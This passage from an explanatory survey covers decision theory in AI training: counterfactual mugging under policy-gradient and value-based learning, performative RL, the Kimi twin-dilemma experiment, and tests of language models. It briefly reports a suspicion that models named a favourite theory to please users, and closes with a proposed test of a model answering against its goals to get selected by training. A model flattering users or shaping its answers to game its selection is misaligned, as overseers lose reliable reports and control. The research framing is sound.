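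However, this protection may encourage them to dare. If Alice counts on the fallback, she gets −1 when Bob dares, whether she dares or yields, and 1 when she dares and he yields. She should therefore dare no matter how likely she thinks he is to yield. If Bob reasons the same way, each gets −1, whereas two drivers afraid of a crash might both have yielded and got 0.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two requirements that Bob might impose before accepting such a clause. The first is that Alice makes the same demand she would have made if he hadn't taken part. The second is that she makes the same demand she would have made if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. Suppose Alice dares only because she expects the fallback. Her program dares whether or not Bob takes part, so she meets the first requirement, but she fails the second because she would have yielded had she known he wouldn't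 take part. Which requirement Bob needs is an open question, and he may find it hard to verify what she would have done.

The theorem also assumes that the players submit their programs independently, can read each other's programs exactly, and believe that others won't treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the main argument to hold when one player commits first, but has not checked this carefully. It also thinks the algorithm in the proof needs reworking, because the algorithm offers the fallback too freely, which encourages others to bargain harder. An agent in a commitment race might also bind itself to an unconditional demand before learning of safe Pareto improvements, and then be unable to accept one.

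## Whether trained systems are implicitly updateless

The agents discussed so far follow a decision theory because somebody stipulated it, but AI companies mostly don't write one into their systems. Much of the training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. One run of a task is an *episode*, and the total reward from it is the *return*. Trainers judge a policy by its average return over many episodes.

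That average is an ex ante value. In a mugging, it would include both the episodes where the coin lands heads and those where it lands tails, weighted by their frequencies instead of a prior. Training might therefore favour the policies that UDT recommends, and produce updateless systems without anyone intending to.

This argument concerns only what the training objective favours. Training may not find the policy that scores best on that objective, and the trained system may reason differently about cases that did not come up in training.

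### The mugging as a training problem

Suppose a system plays the counterfactual mugging millions of times, and let *p* be its chance of paying after tails. After heads, the predictor hands over the $10,000 with probability *p*. The average return is

½ × $10,000*p* − ½ × $100*p* = $4,950*p*,

so the objective favours always paying. (With the trick coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses, the average would be −$89.90*p*, and the objective would favour refusing.) Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, released a software library of training problems with this structure, in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do.

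A method that compares whole policies will learn to pay, and *evolution strategies* come close to doing that comparison. They make many slightly altered copies of a system, score each copy over its own episodes, and move the system towards the copies that did best. A copy that pays 60% of the time averages $2,970, and one that pays 40% of the time averages $1,980, so *p* rises. One commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* expected such a method to learn to pay the driver who rescues people from the desert, since an experimenter can run the system to find out whether it will pay.

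But the predictor has to examine the altered copy. If it examines the original system instead, every copy has the same chance of the prize, and the copy that pays more often ends up $10 an episode worse off.

### Which acts get the credit

*Policy-gradient* methods, which are common in the training of language models, adjust one policy step by step. After each episode, they make the acts the system took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. To do this, they multiply the return by the rate at which the logarithm of the act's probability changes with *p*. That rate is 1/*p* for paying and −1/(1 − *p*) for refusing. The average contributions to the estimated slope are then

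| Episode | Chance | Return | Crediting only acts actually taken | Crediting the simulated choice too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, system pays | *p*/2 | −$100 | −50 | −50 |
| Tails, system refuses | (1 − *p*)/2 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads, prize | *p*/2 | $10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Heads, no prize | (1 − *p*)/2 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −50 | 4,950 |

The fourth column gives the standard estimate. The system does nothing in the heads episodes, so the method has no act to credit with the $10,000. It estimates a loss of 50 per unit of *p* and lowers *p*, although the average return rises by 4,950 per unit. The system learns to refuse, and its winnings shrink towards zero.

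A commenter on the same LessWrong post gives a version for Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the chance that the system takes one box, and let the reward be 10*p* − *x*, where *x* is 1 if it takes one box this time and 0 if it takes both. The method compares several runs of the same system, all with the same *p*, so the runs that take both boxes score 1 higher and training makes that choice more common. Training therefore leads towards always taking both boxes, which earns 0, although always taking one box would earn 9.

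The last column of the table shows how the method can recover the full effect. Suppose the predictor forecasts by running the policy on "tails" and sampling an answer. The trainer can record this answer as one of the system's acts and credit it with the prize that follows. Cooper and colleagues reconcile causal reasoning with the best policy in a similar way, by having the agent treat the simulated choice as possibly its own. If the predictor instead reads *p* directly from the system's internal numbers, the trainer has no sampled choice to credit and must add a term for how the prize changes with the policy, which requires knowing how the predictor works.

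Even following the correct slope may not lead to the best policy. Suppose the predictor runs the policy three times and awards the prize if it pays in at least two of the runs. The chance of the prize is then 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the slope of the average return is 30,000*p*(1 − *p*) − 50. This is negative when *p* is below about 0.17%, because a system that rarely pays will almost never do so in two runs out of three. Such a system would learn to refuse, although it could earn an average of $4,950 an episode by always paying.

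### Learning a value for each situation

*Value-based* methods estimate how much reward follows each act in each situation, and choose the act with the highest estimate more often as training proceeds. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0, so the system refuses. The $10,000 raises its estimate for the heads situation, but the comparison after tails doesn't use that estimate.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that if a value-based agent settles on a policy, its value estimates become accurate, and it comes to choose the acts with the highest estimates, then the policy must be *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is the best one, given how the environment responds to that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from taking one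 box and 10*p* + 5 from taking both. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both boxes every time, which earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

Paying in the mugging isn't ratifiable either, since an agent whose policy is to pay would still be $100 better off refusing after tails. But the theorem applies only if the agent keeps trying every act. An agent that started out paying and never tested its mistakenly low estimate of the value of refusing could go on paying forever, and so follow the best policy by accident.

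Bell and colleagues think this kind of dependence on policies is common outside puzzles. Suppose a self-driving car runs an experiment, choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The experiment may favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, other drivers cut them off more often. The experiment missed this effect because it measured only what happens when a car drives carefully on a given day, without other drivers expecting it.

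Retraining on the new conditions doesn't necessarily help. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) show that when the environment changes in response to the policy, repeated retraining can converge to a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best for the environment it has produced. In the mugging, suppose the system starts by always paying. The trainer holds the predictor's behaviour fixed, so the prize looks certain after heads whatever the system does after tails, and the system learns to refuse. In the next round the predictor offers nothing and refusing is still best, so the policy is stable but earns $0. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work as pursuing stable but suboptimal policies, and looks for an algorithm that converges to the optimal one.

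Another approach is to build the ex ante comparison into the agent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed a small learning agent that uses Kosoy's update rule. The agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. But it handles only problems in which it always faces the same situation, so Aryal and colleagues have not tested it on a case like the mugging, where the agent learns the result of the toss before it acts.

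### When a judge supplies the reward

All these calculations assume that the reward is the money the system receives. A trainer may instead have an overseer score each act. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximise such a score, and finds that their behaviour depends on both the decision theory they use to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it.

An overseer who updates on tails will score paying at −100, while one who evaluates the policy from before the toss will score it at 4,950. With the second overseer, even ordinary policy-gradient training will teach the system to pay, because the credit now goes to an act it actually took. The system might still be maximising its score by purely causal reasoning. It would then behave updatelessly wherever it expected such an overseer, and perhaps nowhere else.

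### Selection by survival

Competition can also select among agents after training ends, and it may reward something other than the average payoff. Soto's comparison with the gambler suggests that updating agents might then survive longer. For example, suppose Omega asks for half of an agent's wealth after tails, and after heads adds 80% to the wealth of an agent that would have paid. Payers gain 15% per round on average. But one win and one loss together multiply a payer's wealth by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so after a hundred rounds with equal numbers of heads and tails, a payer has about half a percent of its original wealth, while a refuser still has all of it. Training that selected for average wealth would produce payers, but after many rounds of the bet, most of the agents with much wealth left would be refusers.

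This is an argument against risking too much of one's wealth rather than against updatelessness, since an updateless agent that valued each doubling of its wealth equally would also refuse. Selection could also favour updateless agents, because agents that update are easier to exploit. Soto doesn't know which effect would dominate in the training of a single system, in competition on Earth or in encounters between distant civilisations. He also thinks a superintelligence's decision theory might depend heavily on the details of its history.

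### Reasoning in new cases

Most training tasks resemble the walker's choice about her umbrella, where updating and choosing the best policy lead to the same acts. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't show which a system would do when the two conflict. Soto points out that training may teach a system rules of thumb, which could extend to unfamiliar cases in several ways.

In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen expects systems that seek reward to behave like causal decision theorists, partly because standard training methods encourage that behaviour on the training tasks. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a system aware of its situation could treat deployment differently. It might reason that its acts gave no evidence about its environment during training, because the method randomised them, but do give evidence after training. The reader also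 noted that the effect of training depends on this randomness. If two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma shared their random numbers, and so always made the same choice, the method would reward cooperation.

The LessWrong post on Kimi reports an experiment on whether such training changes a model's opinions as well as its acts. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt, gave each answer its average score against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 points, a defector averages 1.8 and the whole group averages 0.9. The method therefore encourages defection, even though everyone would be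 worse off if all defected.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a decision theory benchmark, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 changed in the opposite direction. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

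This is good evidence that training on acts can change what a model says about theories. But the experimenters chose a simplified setting that would make the effect easy to detect, and they have no estimate of its size in commercial training. A trainer can also reverse the incentive by rewarding the whole team for its combined score. The experiment doesn't bear directly on updatelessness, because the players observe nothing that would make an updating agent act differently from an updateless one, and an updating evidential agent also cooperates with its twin.

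### Tests of language models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often a language model pays in the counterfactual mugging. In a comment on the Kimi experiment, one of DTBench's developers wrote that the team would like to add updatelessness to the benchmark but that this was not a current priority.

The closest results concern stated preferences. In the same LessWrong post, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory as their favourite in 100 out of 100 samples. The published form of that theory is updateless, so a model that followed it would pay. But a model can name a theory without following it, and one reader suggested that the models were saying what they expected the user to want to hear, since people who bring up such an obscure theory usually like it.

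*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of whether language models cooperate with similar models, includes questions about Newcomb-like problems. One describes Alice, about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and asks whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. An updating agent may have good reason to wear one, because it will take both boxes if it sees the million. The question tests whether a model can work out what Alice should do, and a model could answer correctly even if it would take both boxes itself. The study measures how similar two models are by how often their answers agree.

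*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a more direct test but reports no results. The experimenter tells a model that training will select only models that give a particular answer, which is bad by the model's own goals, and observes whether it gives that answer. If the model thinks the selection is still to come, giving the bad answer may be an ordinary causal way to get selected. To test updatelessness, the experimenter would have to convince the model that the selection is over and that it can no longer gain anything by giving the bad answer.
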